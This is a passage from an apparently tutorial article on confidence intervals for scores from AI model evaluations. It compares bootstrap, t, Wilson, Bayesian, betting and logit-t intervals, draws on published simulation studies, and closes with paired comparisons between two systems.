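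The methods differ most with two scores. The 95% t interval is then 12.7 times as wide as the distance between the scores, the beta version is 10.8 times as wide, and the BCa interval is exactly as wide as that distance. The ordinary studentised interval is infinitely wide.

### The BCa bootstrap

BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". Efron published it in 1987. It uses the same resample averages as the percentile method but reads off different percentiles:

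1. Find the share of resample averages below the original average, and convert it to a position on the normal curve. This is the bias correction, z₀.
2. Calculate the *acceleration*, a, which measures how fast the standard error changes as the target average changes. For an average score, a = skewness/(6√n), the same as k.
3. Replace the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ ± 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ ± 1.96)) )

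where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back to a percentile, and the minus and plus signs in ± 1.96 give the lower and upper ends.

If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula returns the ordinary percentiles. For the ten scores, about 52% of resample averages lie below 0.29, so z₀ is about 0.06. The value of a is also 0.06. The method therefore takes roughly the 5th and 99.1st percentiles, and the interval is about [0.12, 0.58].

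This is the same as the large-sample approximation for the studentised bootstrap. The BCa and studentised intervals both make the full skewness correction, so in theory they are nearly equivalent when n is large. With the ten scores, however, the actual studentised interval extends to 1.02 and the BCa interval to 0.58. The BCa interval cannot go outside the range of the data, and it is too narrow, like the percentile interval, because neither z₀ nor a allows for the uncertainty in s. Hesterberg notes that software could widen the BCa percentiles as the expanded percentile interval does.

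If an evaluator changes the scale of the result, for example from a pass rate to its log-odds, the ends of the BCa interval change in exactly the same way. The t interval and the studentised bootstrap lack this property. DiCiccio and Efron consider it an important practical advantage, because the analyst doesn't have to look for the scale on which the method works best.

### Orders of error

Statisticians compare these methods by how fast their coverage errors shrink as n grows. A one-sided error is the difference between the actual miss rate on one side and 2.5%, and a two-sided error is the difference between total coverage and 95%. The last two columns of the table use Hall's expansion, and Owen added the t interval.

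| Interval | One-sided error shrinks like | Two-sided error shrinks like | Predicted coverage, 30 normal scores | Predicted coverage, 30 exponential scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1/√n | 1/n | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| Percentile | 1/√n | 1/n | 93.7% | 91.4% |
| BCa | 1/n | 1/n | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Studentised | 1/n | 1/n | 95.0% | 95.0% |

An interval whose one-sided error shrinks like 1/n is *second-order accurate*. Its advantage over an interval whose error shrinks like 1/√n grows with n, since multiplying n by 100 divides the first error by 100 and the second by only 10. But all four methods have total coverage errors of order 1/n, because the larger one-sided errors of the t and percentile intervals cancel.

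The order also doesn't determine the size of the error at a given n. An error of 10/n is larger than an error of 1/√n until n reaches 100. With ten normal scores, the percentile and BCa intervals are too narrow, which lowers their coverage by about four percentage points, while the t interval loses none. BCa has the better order, but allowing for the uncertainty in s, as the t interval does, matters more here than correcting for skewness, as BCa does.

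For the studentised bootstrap, the expansion gives

coverage ≈ 0.95 + (0.497 × skewness² − 0.332 × excess kurtosis) / n

The two terms are almost equal for exponential scores, which explains the perfect figure in the table, but not for other shapes. For the ten scores, the formula predicts a coverage of 102%, which is impossible. For log-normal scores, which have a very long tail and an excess kurtosis of 111, it predicts a negative coverage at n = 18. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that, in one set of simulations, Hall's formulas for n = 18 came very close to the average coverage for samples of 16 to 20 for every distribution except the log-normal.

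The formula also suggests that heavy tails without skewness favour the t interval, because they slightly raise its coverage but lower that of the studentised bootstrap. *Confidence Intervals for Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo Estimators* (L'Ecuyer, Nakayama and colleagues, 2023) tested such a case, estimating integrals from a few randomised repetitions. The t intervals had clearly inadequate coverage in only 3 of 2,400 test problems, compared with 81 for the studentised bootstrap and almost 1,700 for the percentile bootstrap. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) attributes the t interval's success to near symmetry and high kurtosis. The result provides little evidence about hard agent tasks, where scores are skewed because most are low and a few are high.

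### Where a bootstrap earns its place

Hesterberg calls it backward to use a bootstrap for small samples and a t interval for large ones, as many people do. In a small sample, the percentile bootstrap interval loses more accuracy by being too narrow than it gains by partly correcting for skewness. The balance shifts in its favor as n grows, because the error from narrowness shrinks like 1/n and the one-sided error from skewness shrinks only like 1/√n. For exponential scores, the percentile interval becomes more accurate than the t interval at about 35 observations.

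The mistake of reserving the t interval for large samples also appears in AI evaluation software. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a tool that offers percentile and BCa bootstrap intervals and lists the t interval as a method for means "with large samples". The tool is for very large test sets, where the narrowness of bootstrap intervals hardly matters, but an evaluator who followed the same advice with ten episodes would choose a bootstrap interval, which is less reliable than the t interval at that sample size.

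The case for the studentised bootstrap is strongest with a moderate number of strongly skewed scores. To meet Hesterberg's strict standard on each side with exponential data, the studentised bootstrap needs about 100 observations, the skewness-adjusted t interval about 220, the percentile bootstrap about 2,400 and the ordinary t interval about 4,800. The studentised bootstrap is therefore a good candidate for a few hundred partial-credit scores, running times or costs, provided the sample contains enough of the long tail to show its shape.

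The other good use is for statistics without a simple standard error. *F1*, a common score for systems that classify text, is an example. It combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really belong to the category) and recall (the share of texts in the category that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is not an average of episode scores or a pass rate, so the t and Wilson intervals do not apply to it directly. The percentile and BCa methods need only the value of F1 in each resample. The studentised bootstrap also needs a standard error in each resample, and if there is no formula for it, the evaluator must run a second bootstrap inside the first. With 2,000 outer resamples and 50 inner resamples for each, this takes 102,000 calculations of F1.

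DiCiccio and Efron illustrate the possible gain with a correlation between two blood measurements in 20 patients. If the measurements are normal, the exact 90% interval is [0.47, 0.86]. A BCa interval from a bootstrap that also assumes normality matches it to two decimal places, while the usual formula, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, gives [0.55, 0.90]. The example is favourable because the resamples come from the correct type of distribution. They write that the small-sample advantages have been "less striking" when the resamples come directly from the observed data.

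Small samples and scores near 0 or 1 cause problems for F1 too. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, therefore proposes adding a few invented results before resampling. For a pass rate, the simplest version adds one pass and one failure. If a system passes all 30 episodes, every ordinary resample has an average of 1, so the percentile interval is the single point 1. With the two additions, each resample consists of 32 results drawn from a set that contains one failure, and the interval becomes about [0.91, 1]. For F1, Anglin adds results to the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The additions have little effect on the estimate from a large sample but move the estimate from a small one towards the middle of the scale. For a plain pass rate, the Wilson interval has a similar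 effect without resampling and gives [0.89, 1] for the same 30 passes.

### What no interval can guarantee

Almost every method so far is approximate, and Bahadur and Savage's theorem explains why. Suppose most of an agent's episodes cost $1, but one in 10,000 gets out of control and costs $100,000. The average cost is about $11. An evaluator who runs ten episodes has a 99.9% chance of seeing only costs of $1, as if the average were $1. That chance would be the same if the rare cost were ten or a thousand times as high.

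The theorem extends this result to any collection of distributions in which every distribution has a finite average, every number is the average of at least one distribution, and a mixture of any two distributions is also in the collection. If a method's interval contains the true average with at least 95% probability for all of these distributions, it also contains any other number with at least 95% probability. The guarantee is then useless, because the interval almost always includes values far from the true average. More data or a better bootstrap cannot solve this problem. An evaluator who reports average costs or running times has to assume something about the tail or set a limit at which every episode stops.

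A limit on the scores makes a guarantee possible, as in the Hoeffding interval for scores between 0 and 1. Its half-width is

√( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

which is 0.43 for n = 10, 0.25 for n = 30 and 0.14 for n = 100. It is the same whatever the scores are, so a system that always scores close to 0.5 gets as wide an interval as one that alternates between 0 and 1. *Empirical Bernstein* intervals use the observed variance to become narrower, but they pay for the uncertainty in it. With ten episodes, that correction alone is larger than 1 in the usual formula, so the interval covers the whole scale.

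*Betting intervals* are a more recent approach that works much better with few scores. For each possible value m of the target average, a hypothetical gambler puts $0.50 into each of two accounts. After every score x, the gambler multiplies the first account by ½(1 + x/m) and the second by ½(1 + (1 − x)/(1 − m)). The first account grows when scores are above m, and the second grows when they are below m. If m is the true average, both factors have an expected value of 1, so the expected total stays at $1 and the chance of ending with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval therefore consists of all values of m for which the gambler ends with less than $20.

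For the ten scores, this interval is about [0.09, 0.67], only about a tenth wider than the t interval. Its coverage is at least 95% for any distribution of independent scores between 0 and 1. More refined versions adjust the stakes as the scores come in. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) found that betting intervals were usually narrower than empirical Bernstein ones in its tests.

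Owen describes guaranteed intervals for bounded scores as much wider than those based on the central limit theorem, and the difference is especially clear when the scores vary little. If all ten scores were very close to 0.5, the t interval would be extremely short, but the simple betting interval would run from 0.26 to 0.74, because it has to allow for rare scores near 0 or 1 that could easily be absent from ten episodes.

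Some of this width is unavoidable. A system with a true pass rate of 74% passes ten episodes in a row about 5% of the time. After ten passes out of ten, any method that guarantees 95% coverage must include every pass rate above about 74%. The simple betting interval extends further, down to 53%.

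## Simulations for one system with independent episodes

The formulas for coverage are least accurate with few episodes, where the choice of interval matters most. A simulation replaces the formula with counting. The researcher invents a system whose true average is known and then follows four steps:

1. Choose a distribution of scores, such as a pass with probability 0.9 and a failure otherwise, and note its average.
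2. Draw n scores from it at random and calculate the interval.
3. Check whether the interval contains the known average.
4. Repeat many times. The share of intervals that contain the average is the coverage.

The estimated coverage has sampling error. If the true coverage is 95%, an estimate from 2,000 repetitions has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about half a percentage point.

For pass/fail scores, coverage can be calculated exactly instead of simulated. The number of passes in n episodes has only n + 1 possible values, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each. The exact coverage is the sum of the probabilities of the values whose interval contains the true pass rate. The exact figures in this section come from this calculation, which also shows which pass rates produce a study's average result.

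### The three designs

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated pass/fail scores in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They drew 100 pass rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each pass rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 episodes), for a total of 80,000 evaluations. They repeated the whole experiment five times. They computed bootstrap intervals using the percentile method with 10,000 resamples.

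Anglin simulated fixed pass rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, with 10 to 250 episodes. The rates are mostly high because the study is about text classification, which language models often do well. The study compares the normal interval (also called the Wald interval) with several special formulas for pass rates and with three kinds of bootstrap.

Arawjo covered the widest range of scores, with 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, 14 distributions of partial credit between 0 and 1, and 13 distributions of rubric scores from 1 to 5. Arawjo ran 2,000 repetitions for each combination of distribution and sample size. The main results are averages over all distributions of one type, along with the lowest coverage in any single combination.

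All three studies also simulated other situations, such as comparisons between two systems or clustered episodes, which later sections take up.

### When every episode agrees

When a system passes or fails every episode, the normal, t and percentile intervals all shrink to a single point, which misses the true pass rate unless that rate is exactly 0 or 1. For a system with pass rate p, the probability of such a sample is

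pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| True pass rate | n = 10 | n = 15 | n = 20 | n = 30 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 21% | 12% | 4.2% | 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 46% | 36% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 74% | 67% | 55% | 13% |

*Probability that all n episodes have the same result.*

These probabilities put a ceiling on coverage. At a pass rate of 95% with ten episodes, no method that shrinks to a point can cover the true rate more than 40% of the time. Anglin found coverage of 0.401 for the normal interval and 0.381 for the percentile bootstrap in this case, so almost every miss came from a sample of ten passes. With 20 episodes, both methods had a coverage of 0.66. (The exact figure for the normal interval is 0.64.)

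The errors are also nearly all in the same direction. After ten passes out of ten, the interval contains only 100%, which is too high. Anglin found that when the percentile bootstrap missed a high pass rate, the interval usually lay entirely above it. A developer who uses these methods on a good system will therefore tend to overstate how good it is.

The same cause explains the best-known result from Bowyer and colleagues, whose 95% normal intervals covered the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 episodes. When every pass rate is equally likely, every number of passes from 0 to N is equally likely, so all episodes agree in 2/(N + 1) of samples. The table separates these samples from the rest. The 92.5% is the published figure, and the other coverages come from an exact calculation for the same design.

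| Episodes (N) | Samples in which all agree | Coverage, all samples | Coverage, samples with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 18% | 77% | 94% |
| 30 | 6% | 87% | 94% |
| 100 | 2% | 92.5% | 94% |

So 2% of the samples account for most of the shortfall at N = 100. The normal interval does much better when a sample contains both passes and failures, but in this design it still contains the true rate only about 80% of the time after 99 passes and one failure.

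The t interval has the same problem, because a larger multiplier still gives a width of zero when the standard error is zero. With three pass/fail episodes it is useless, since it is a single point if all three agree and otherwise extends 1.43 on each side of the average, which is more than the whole scale from 0 to 1. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Student's theory requires s to be independent of the average, but the average of pass/fail scores determines s.

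Arawjo's averages over 12 pass rates show how the main methods compare:

| Method | Coverage, n = 15 | Coverage, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Studentised bootstrap | 0.598 | 0.875 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.678 | 0.929 |
| Normal | 0.691 | 0.913 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.694 | 0.914 |
| t | 0.722 | 0.914 |
| Wilson | 0.956 | 0.946 |

The studentised bootstrap comes last, probably because it has trouble with resamples in which every score is the same. The lowest coverage in any combination was 0.166 for the t interval and all the ordinary bootstraps, compared with 0.908 for Wilson. One would expect roughly 0.166 for ten episodes at a pass rate of 2% or 98%.

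### The Wilson interval

The normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate. Edwin Wilson's method of 1927 calculates it separately for each possible true rate. It includes every rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a system passes all 20 episodes. If its true pass rate were 0.9, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/20) = 0.067 and the observed rate of 1 would be 1.5 standard errors away, so the interval includes 0.9. If the true rate were 0.8, the standard error would be 0.089 and the observed rate would be 2.2 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 0.8.

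Solving the inequality for p gives both ends at once. With p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96, they are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

When every episode passes, the upper end is 1 and the lower end is n/(n + z²), which is 20/23.84 = 0.84 in this example.

The middle of the interval is (passes + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which is the pass rate after adding about two passes and two failures to the data. The *Agresti–Coull interval* is a simpler version, the normal interval calculated after adding two of each. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* includes every pass rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. Its coverage is at least 95% for every pass rate and every n, which usually makes it a little wider.

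Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. The calculation starts with all pass rates equally plausible, updates that distribution with the results and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution. This starting point has the same effect as adding one pass and one failure to the results, as Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap does for pass rates.

| Method | 17 passes out of 20 | 20 passes out of 20 |
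|---|---|---|
| Normal | [0.69, 1.01] | [1, 1] |
| t | [0.68, 1.02] | [1, 1] |
| Percentile bootstrap | [0.70, 1.00] | [1, 1] |
| Wilson | [0.64, 0.95] | [0.84, 1] |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | [0.64, 0.95] | [0.84, 1.00] |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | [0.64, 0.95] | [0.86, 1] |
| Clopper–Pearson | [0.62, 0.97] | [0.83, 1] |

The bottom four methods nearly agree. With 17 passes, the t interval is too high at both ends, since it includes impossible rates above 1 and leaves out plausible ones between 0.64 and 0.68. An evaluator could cap the interval at 1, but this would not correct the lower end.

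In Anglin's simulations, the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%. Its lowest coverage was 89%, at a pass rate of 95% with 11 episodes. In that case, nine passes give an interval whose upper end is 94.9%, just below the true rate. Agresti–Coull's coverage never fell below 92.5%. The pseudo-count bootstrap had coverage of about 95% or above when it added one pass and one failure. Adding two of each overcorrected, and the interval's upper end was often below the true rate.

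Wilson's coverage can be lower at pass rates higher than these studies tested. At a true rate of 99.2%, 20 episodes produce 20 passes 85% of the time, and the interval then contains the true rate. Even one failure lowers the upper end to 0.991, below the true rate, so the coverage is only 0.85. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for an evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage for a very reliable system. Its interval is only slightly wider here, with a lower end of 0.83 instead of 0.84 after 20 passes.

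### How the choice of pass rates changes the result

An average coverage describes a method together with the list of pass rates that the researcher chose. The exact calculation for 15 episodes reproduces Arawjo's averages for the t and Wilson intervals and shows what lies behind them:

| True pass rate | t interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
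| 20% or 80% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 92% | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 2% or 98% | 0.26 | 0.96 |

Seven of Arawjo's 12 pass rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. With only the other five, the t interval's average coverage would be 0.96 instead of 0.72. If all pass rates were equally likely, as in the design of Bowyer and colleagues, the average would be 0.84. The Wilson interval's average coverage is between 0.95 and 0.96 in all three cases.

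The t interval's 72% coverage with 15 episodes applies to tests that systems mostly pass or mostly fail. Such tests are common, because benchmarks tend to be very hard when they are new and easy a year or two later. The t interval is fine for a test that a system passes about half the time, and at 30% or 70% it is slightly more accurate than Wilson. But the evaluator doesn't know the true rate in advance, so Wilson is the safer choice because its accuracy depends much less on that rate. Wilson intervals are also only slightly wider, with an average width of 0.209 over all of Arawjo's pass/fail simulations, compared with 0.205 for the t interval.

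The Bayesian result needs more caution because Bowyer and colleagues drew the pass rates from the same distribution that their Bayesian interval assumes. Under that condition, the average coverage of a Bayesian interval necessarily equals its stated level, so the close match in their main experiment is no evidence that the method works when the pass rates follow a different distribution. Their additional experiments, in which the pass rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, or were fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, provide better evidence. When the rates clustered, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small N, but this problem faded fairly quickly as N grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal interval.

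### Is the normal interval good enough?

Miller recommends the normal interval for average scores. The central limit theorem applies if the number of questions is large and the scores have a finite variance, as scores between 0 and 1 always do. Miller therefore considers a bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The benchmarks in Miller's opening example have 164, 2,500 and 5,000 questions.

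Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, but they object that an evaluator can't easily tell beforehand whether N is large enough, because that depends on the circumstances. They consider it safer to always use the Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are about as easy to calculate as the normal interval, no worse when N is large, and much better when N is small. They deliberately don't name a threshold for N below which the normal interval is always wrong.

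Neither paper recommends a bootstrap for a plain average. Miller considers it unnecessary, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage was about as poor as the normal interval's. They still disagree about which method should be the default for tests of moderate size.

Miller's smallest example has 164 questions. With 137 passes, close to the score of one of Miller's imaginary models, the normal interval is [0.78, 0.89] and the Wilson interval is [0.77, 0.88]. The difference would affect hardly any decision. But if the true pass rate on these questions is 98%, the system fails about three of them on average, and the exact coverage of the normal interval is only 0.84. By Cochran's rule, a pass rate of 98% requires about 1,200 episodes.

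The number of questions alone is thus a poor guide, and the number of passes or failures, whichever is smaller, matters more. Miller's advice holds for large benchmarks on which systems have plenty of both. For pass/fail scores in general, Bowyer and colleagues have the better rule, because the Wilson interval removes the need to judge whether the sample is large enough and has no disadvantage when it is.

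Their case is weaker for other kinds of scores. The Wilson formula relies on the pass rate determining the variance, but an average partial-credit score doesn't determine it. Two systems can both average 0.5 when one scores 0.5 every time and the other alternates between 0 and 1. Bowyer and colleagues did not simulate averages of partial-credit scores, so they offer no replacement for s/√n there.

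### F1 scores

Miller's exception for complicated statistics covers F1, but here too the percentile bootstrap gives intervals that are too short.

Anglin simulated classifiers with precision and recall between 0.50 and 0.95 and applied them to samples of 30 to 500 texts, of which 10% on average belonged to the category of interest. Each condition had 1,000 samples of each size. The percentile bootstrap's coverage rarely reached even 90% with 30 to 100 texts, and was still often below 95% with 100 to 300. The relevant sample is much smaller than the total number of texts, since 30 texts contain only about three from the category on average, and 4% of samples of that size contain none.

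Adding one invented result to each of the four counts behind F1 brought the coverage to about 95% in almost every condition. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian interval for F1 also adds one to each count, and its coverage was close to the stated level, while the percentile bootstrap's was too low. However, they again drew the true proportions from the distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, so Anglin's fixed values of precision and recall are a more demanding test of adding one to each count.

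### Partial credit

Five of Arawjo's 14 partial-credit distributions are symmetric, ranging from a single central peak to scores concentrated at both ends. Five more are smooth but skewed. The remaining four are a mildly skewed curve, a mixture of a weak and a strong group, one with 70% of scores at exactly 0, and one with 70% at exactly 1.

| Method | Coverage, n = 15 | Coverage, n = 100 | Lowest in any combination |
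|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.374 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.874 | 0.947 | 0.345 |
| t | 0.879 | 0.940 | 0.376 |
| Studentised bootstrap | 0.888 | 0.949 | 0.327 |
| Logit-t | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.904 |

The ranking of the first three methods by coverage changes with n much as the theory predicts. The t interval has the highest coverage of the three at n = 15, but BCa has higher coverage than the t interval by n = 50 (0.934 against 0.927), and the percentile bootstrap matches the t interval by n = 100. None of these differences is large. With 15 partial-credit scores, the t interval's coverage is less than two percentage points higher than the percentile bootstrap's, and both are well below 95%.

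The studentised bootstrap has slightly higher coverage than the t interval at n = 15 and n = 100 but slightly lower coverage at n = 50 (0.922 against 0.927), and its intervals are about 9% wider on average. Arawjo also tested a *smooth bootstrap*, which adds a little random noise to the resampled scores. The paper describes it as the one bootstrap that maintains 95% coverage for partial credit and rubric scores, but in these single-system simulations its coverage with 15 partial-credit scores was only 0.888.

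As with pass rates, the averages hide a wide range. The symmetric distributions cause the t interval little trouble. If its coverage was 95% on those five, it must have averaged about 84% on the other nine to produce the overall figure of 0.879. Skewness identifies the likely culprits:

| Distribution | Skewness | Episodes needed by Cochran's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Five symmetric shapes | 0 | no minimum |
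| Mild skew, Beta(2, 5) | 0.6 | 9 |
| Moderate skew, Beta(2, 8) | 0.8 | 17 |
| 70% zeros, the rest around 0.33 | 1.8 | 79 |
| Extreme skew, Beta(0.35, 6) | 2.5 | 160 |

Beta(a, b) is a family of distributions between 0 and 1, where a and b set the shape. In the last row, most scores are close to 0 and a few are much higher, with an average of 0.055. The mirror images of the last three shapes, with most scores near 1, are equally difficult.

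Skewness alone does not explain the lowest coverage figures. Even for the most skewed shape, the Edgeworth expansion predicts coverage of about 0.85 at n = 15, far above 0.376. Samples whose scores are all identical or nearly identical would explain the low coverage better. The logit-t method has a special rule for such samples, and its coverage never fell below 0.904. But the distributions as described should rarely produce identical scores, so the cause remains uncertain.

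### The logit-t interval

The logit-t interval is a t interval on the scale of *log-odds*. The log-odds of an average m is ln(m/(1 − m)), which is 0 at m = 0.5 and goes to minus or plus infinity as m approaches 0 or 1. The usual construction has three steps:

1. Convert the average to log-odds.
2. Divide the standard error by m(1 − m), which converts it to the new scale, and calculate the t interval there.
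3. Convert both ends back with 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Converting each score to log-odds separately would not work, because a score of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and averaging the log-odds generally gives a different result from taking the log-odds of the average score.

The ten scores of the running example average 0.29, which has a log-odds of −0.895. The standard error on this scale is 0.117/(0.29 × 0.71) = 0.568. The log-odds interval is −0.895 ± 2.262 × 0.568, or −2.18 to 0.39, which converts back to [0.10, 0.60]. The ordinary t interval was [0.03, 0.55], and Johnson's skewness-adjusted interval was [0.11, 0.63].

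The conversion moves the interval towards the middle of the scale, which is usually the right direction because scores with a low average tend to have a long tail above the average, and scores with a high average tend to have one below it. The method therefore corrects for skewness without estimating it from a few scores. Johnson's adjustment and the bootstraps rely on such an estimate, which is their weakness. The interval's endpoints also can't fall below 0 or above 1. In Arawjo's simulations, the interval was only about 4% wider than the t interval on average.

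If all scores are the same, the standard error is still zero, and the log-odds is infinite if the average is exactly 0 or 1. Arawjo's version then uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is [0.83, 1] after 20 perfect scores.

The method infers the direction of the skewness from the average, and this inference can be wrong. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task and scoring 1, and otherwise completes only the easy part and scores between 0.38 and 0.42. Its true average is 0.46. In 21% of samples of 15 episodes, the agent never completes the task, so all the scores are close to 0.40 and the interval is too short to include 0.46. The coverage is therefore at most 79%. The t interval and the bootstraps fail on exactly the same samples.

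None of Arawjo's skewed distributions has this form. In each, most scores lie towards one end of the scale and the long tail extends towards the other, which suits the log-odds conversion. The coverage of 0.954 is good evidence for tests with scores like these. On a test that awards the same partial credit for most attempts, an evaluator should plot the scores first and shouldn't rely on any interval from 15 episodes if rare complete successes are plausible.

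### Rubric scores

Rubric scores from 1 to 5 gave the methods far less trouble. With 15 episodes, Arawjo found these coverages:

| Method | Coverage, n = 15 | Lowest in any combination |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.921 | 0.834 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.921 | 0.809 |
| t | 0.945 | 0.927 |
| Logit-t | 0.961 | 0.938 |
| Studentised bootstrap | 0.966 | 0.892 |

At n = 100, all five methods were between 0.946 and 0.953.

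The t interval does well here because the invented scores are not very skewed. Arawjo generated most of them by drawing from a normal distribution and rounding to a whole number from 1 to 5. The most skewed of the 13 distributions has a skewness of about 0.8, and Cochran's rule requires only about 15 episodes for that. The percentile bootstrap's coverage of 0.921 also matches the theoretical value for 15 normal scores if the interval's only fault is being too narrow.

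Real rubric scores can be much more lopsided than the simulated ones. Even in the simulated distribution closest to the top of the scale, only about half of the scores are 5. If a system instead got 5 in 95% of episodes and 1 in the rest, its scores would be equivalent to pass/fail scores on a different scale. Rescaling the scores rescales the t interval in the same way, so its coverage at n = 15 would be 0.54, as in the earlier table. Coverage depends less on how many different scores the rubric allows than on whether the system regularly gets more than one of them.

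Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 episodes. The simulations fully support this advice for pass/fail scores. For rubric scores, the advice is stricter than the single-system results require. With 50 episodes, the percentile bootstrap had a coverage of 0.940 and the t interval 0.946, a difference too small to change most conclusions.

Coverage also doesn't measure how far an interval misses the true average. Arawjo therefore also reports an *interval score*, which is the interval's width plus, if it misses, 40 times its distance from the true average. A lower score is better. The percentile bootstrap scores slightly better than the t interval for both rubric scores (0.907 against 0.919) and partial credit (0.187 against 0.192), because its intervals are shorter and many of its extra misses are small. An evaluator who labels an interval "95%" still needs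 the coverage to match. The logit-t interval has the needed coverage and a better interval score than either, with 0.853 for rubric scores and 0.169 for partial credit.

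## Simulations for the difference between two systems

Evaluators often want to know whether one system is better than another, for example, whether a new agent is better than the previous version. The target average is then the average difference between the two systems' scores over new items. An interval that excludes 0 is evidence that one system is better. When both systems attempt the same items, this average difference is usually easier to estimate than either system's average, and the t interval often has better coverage for it.

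### Paired differences

Suppose systems A and B each attempt the same 20 items once, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 12 | 5 |
| **A fails** | 1 | 2 |

A passes 17 of the 20 items and B passes 13, so A's pass rate is 0.20 higher. The *paired difference* on an item is A's score minus B's. It is 1 on five items, −1 on one item and 0 on the other 14. The paired t interval is the ordinary t interval for these 20 numbers. Their average is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.117, so with a multiplier of 2.093 the interval is [−0.04, 0.44].

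Miller gives the variance of the average difference as

[ Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) ] / n

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two systems tend to succeed on the same items. A sample with many easy items then raises both averages and has little effect on the difference. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated leaves out the covariance and gives a standard error of 0.137 instead of 0.117.

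If both systems have the same variance and their scores have correlation r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but this is an arithmetic error. The covariance is 1/24, and subtracting twice that from 1/6 leaves 1/12, which is half. The correlation comes from the items, since the randomness in one system's answers is independent of the randomness in the other's. Pairing therefore helps less when the systems answer the same item inconsistently.

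For pass/fail scores, the variance of a single paired difference is the share of items on which the systems disagree, minus the square of the true difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare language models with their compressed versions, which give the same result as the originals on most items. If two versions each pass 80% of items and disagree on 10%, a normal interval of ±10 percentage points requires about 40 items with pairing and about 120 without it.

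The gain from pairing varies between tests. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares models' results on original and altered images. Pairing reduced the standard error of the change in accuracy by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured images.

Pairing requires both systems' scores on every item. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that two published averages are not enough to calculate the standard error of their difference. The averages also don't show whether a system gained a little on most tasks or a lot on a few.

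### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the question

Many readers compare systems by checking whether their separate error bars overlap, but this can miss a difference that a paired interval detects. Suppose B passes 70 of 100 items, and A passes those 70 and eight more. The Wilson intervals are [0.69, 0.85] for A and [0.60, 0.78] for B, which overlap considerably. The paired t interval for the difference is [0.03, 0.13], which excludes 0.

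With equal standard errors, two separate 95% normal intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. An interval for the difference excludes 0 much earlier, when the averages are 1.96 × √(2(1 − r)) standard errors apart:

| Correlation between the systems' scores | Difference needed to exclude 0, in standard errors of one average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 |
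| 0.5 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 |

If the normal intervals for two systems' average scores do not overlap, the normal interval for the difference always excludes 0, because the standard error of the difference cannot exceed the sum of the two systems' standard errors.

Narrower error bars can make it more accurate to judge a difference between independent samples by whether their bars overlap. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that overlap between 84% intervals best matched a two-sample test with a 5% error rate. In one typical case without a true difference, 95% intervals failed to overlap only 0.5% of the time. For paired data, no single level works because the right one changes with the correlation; at a correlation of 0.5, it would be 67%. A chart that compares systems should show an interval for the difference itself.

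### What subtraction does to skewness

Subtracting paired scores can remove skewness as well as variance. If swapping two systems would not change the joint distribution of their scores, a paired difference of 0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3, so the differences have zero skewness even if the original scores are heavily skewed. When the systems differ slightly, most of the skewness usually cancels.

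This fails when one system wins nearly every disagreement. For pass/fail scores, let D be the true difference in pass rates and S the share of items on which the systems disagree. The skewness of the paired differences is

D(1 − 3S + 2D²) / (S − D²)^(3/2)

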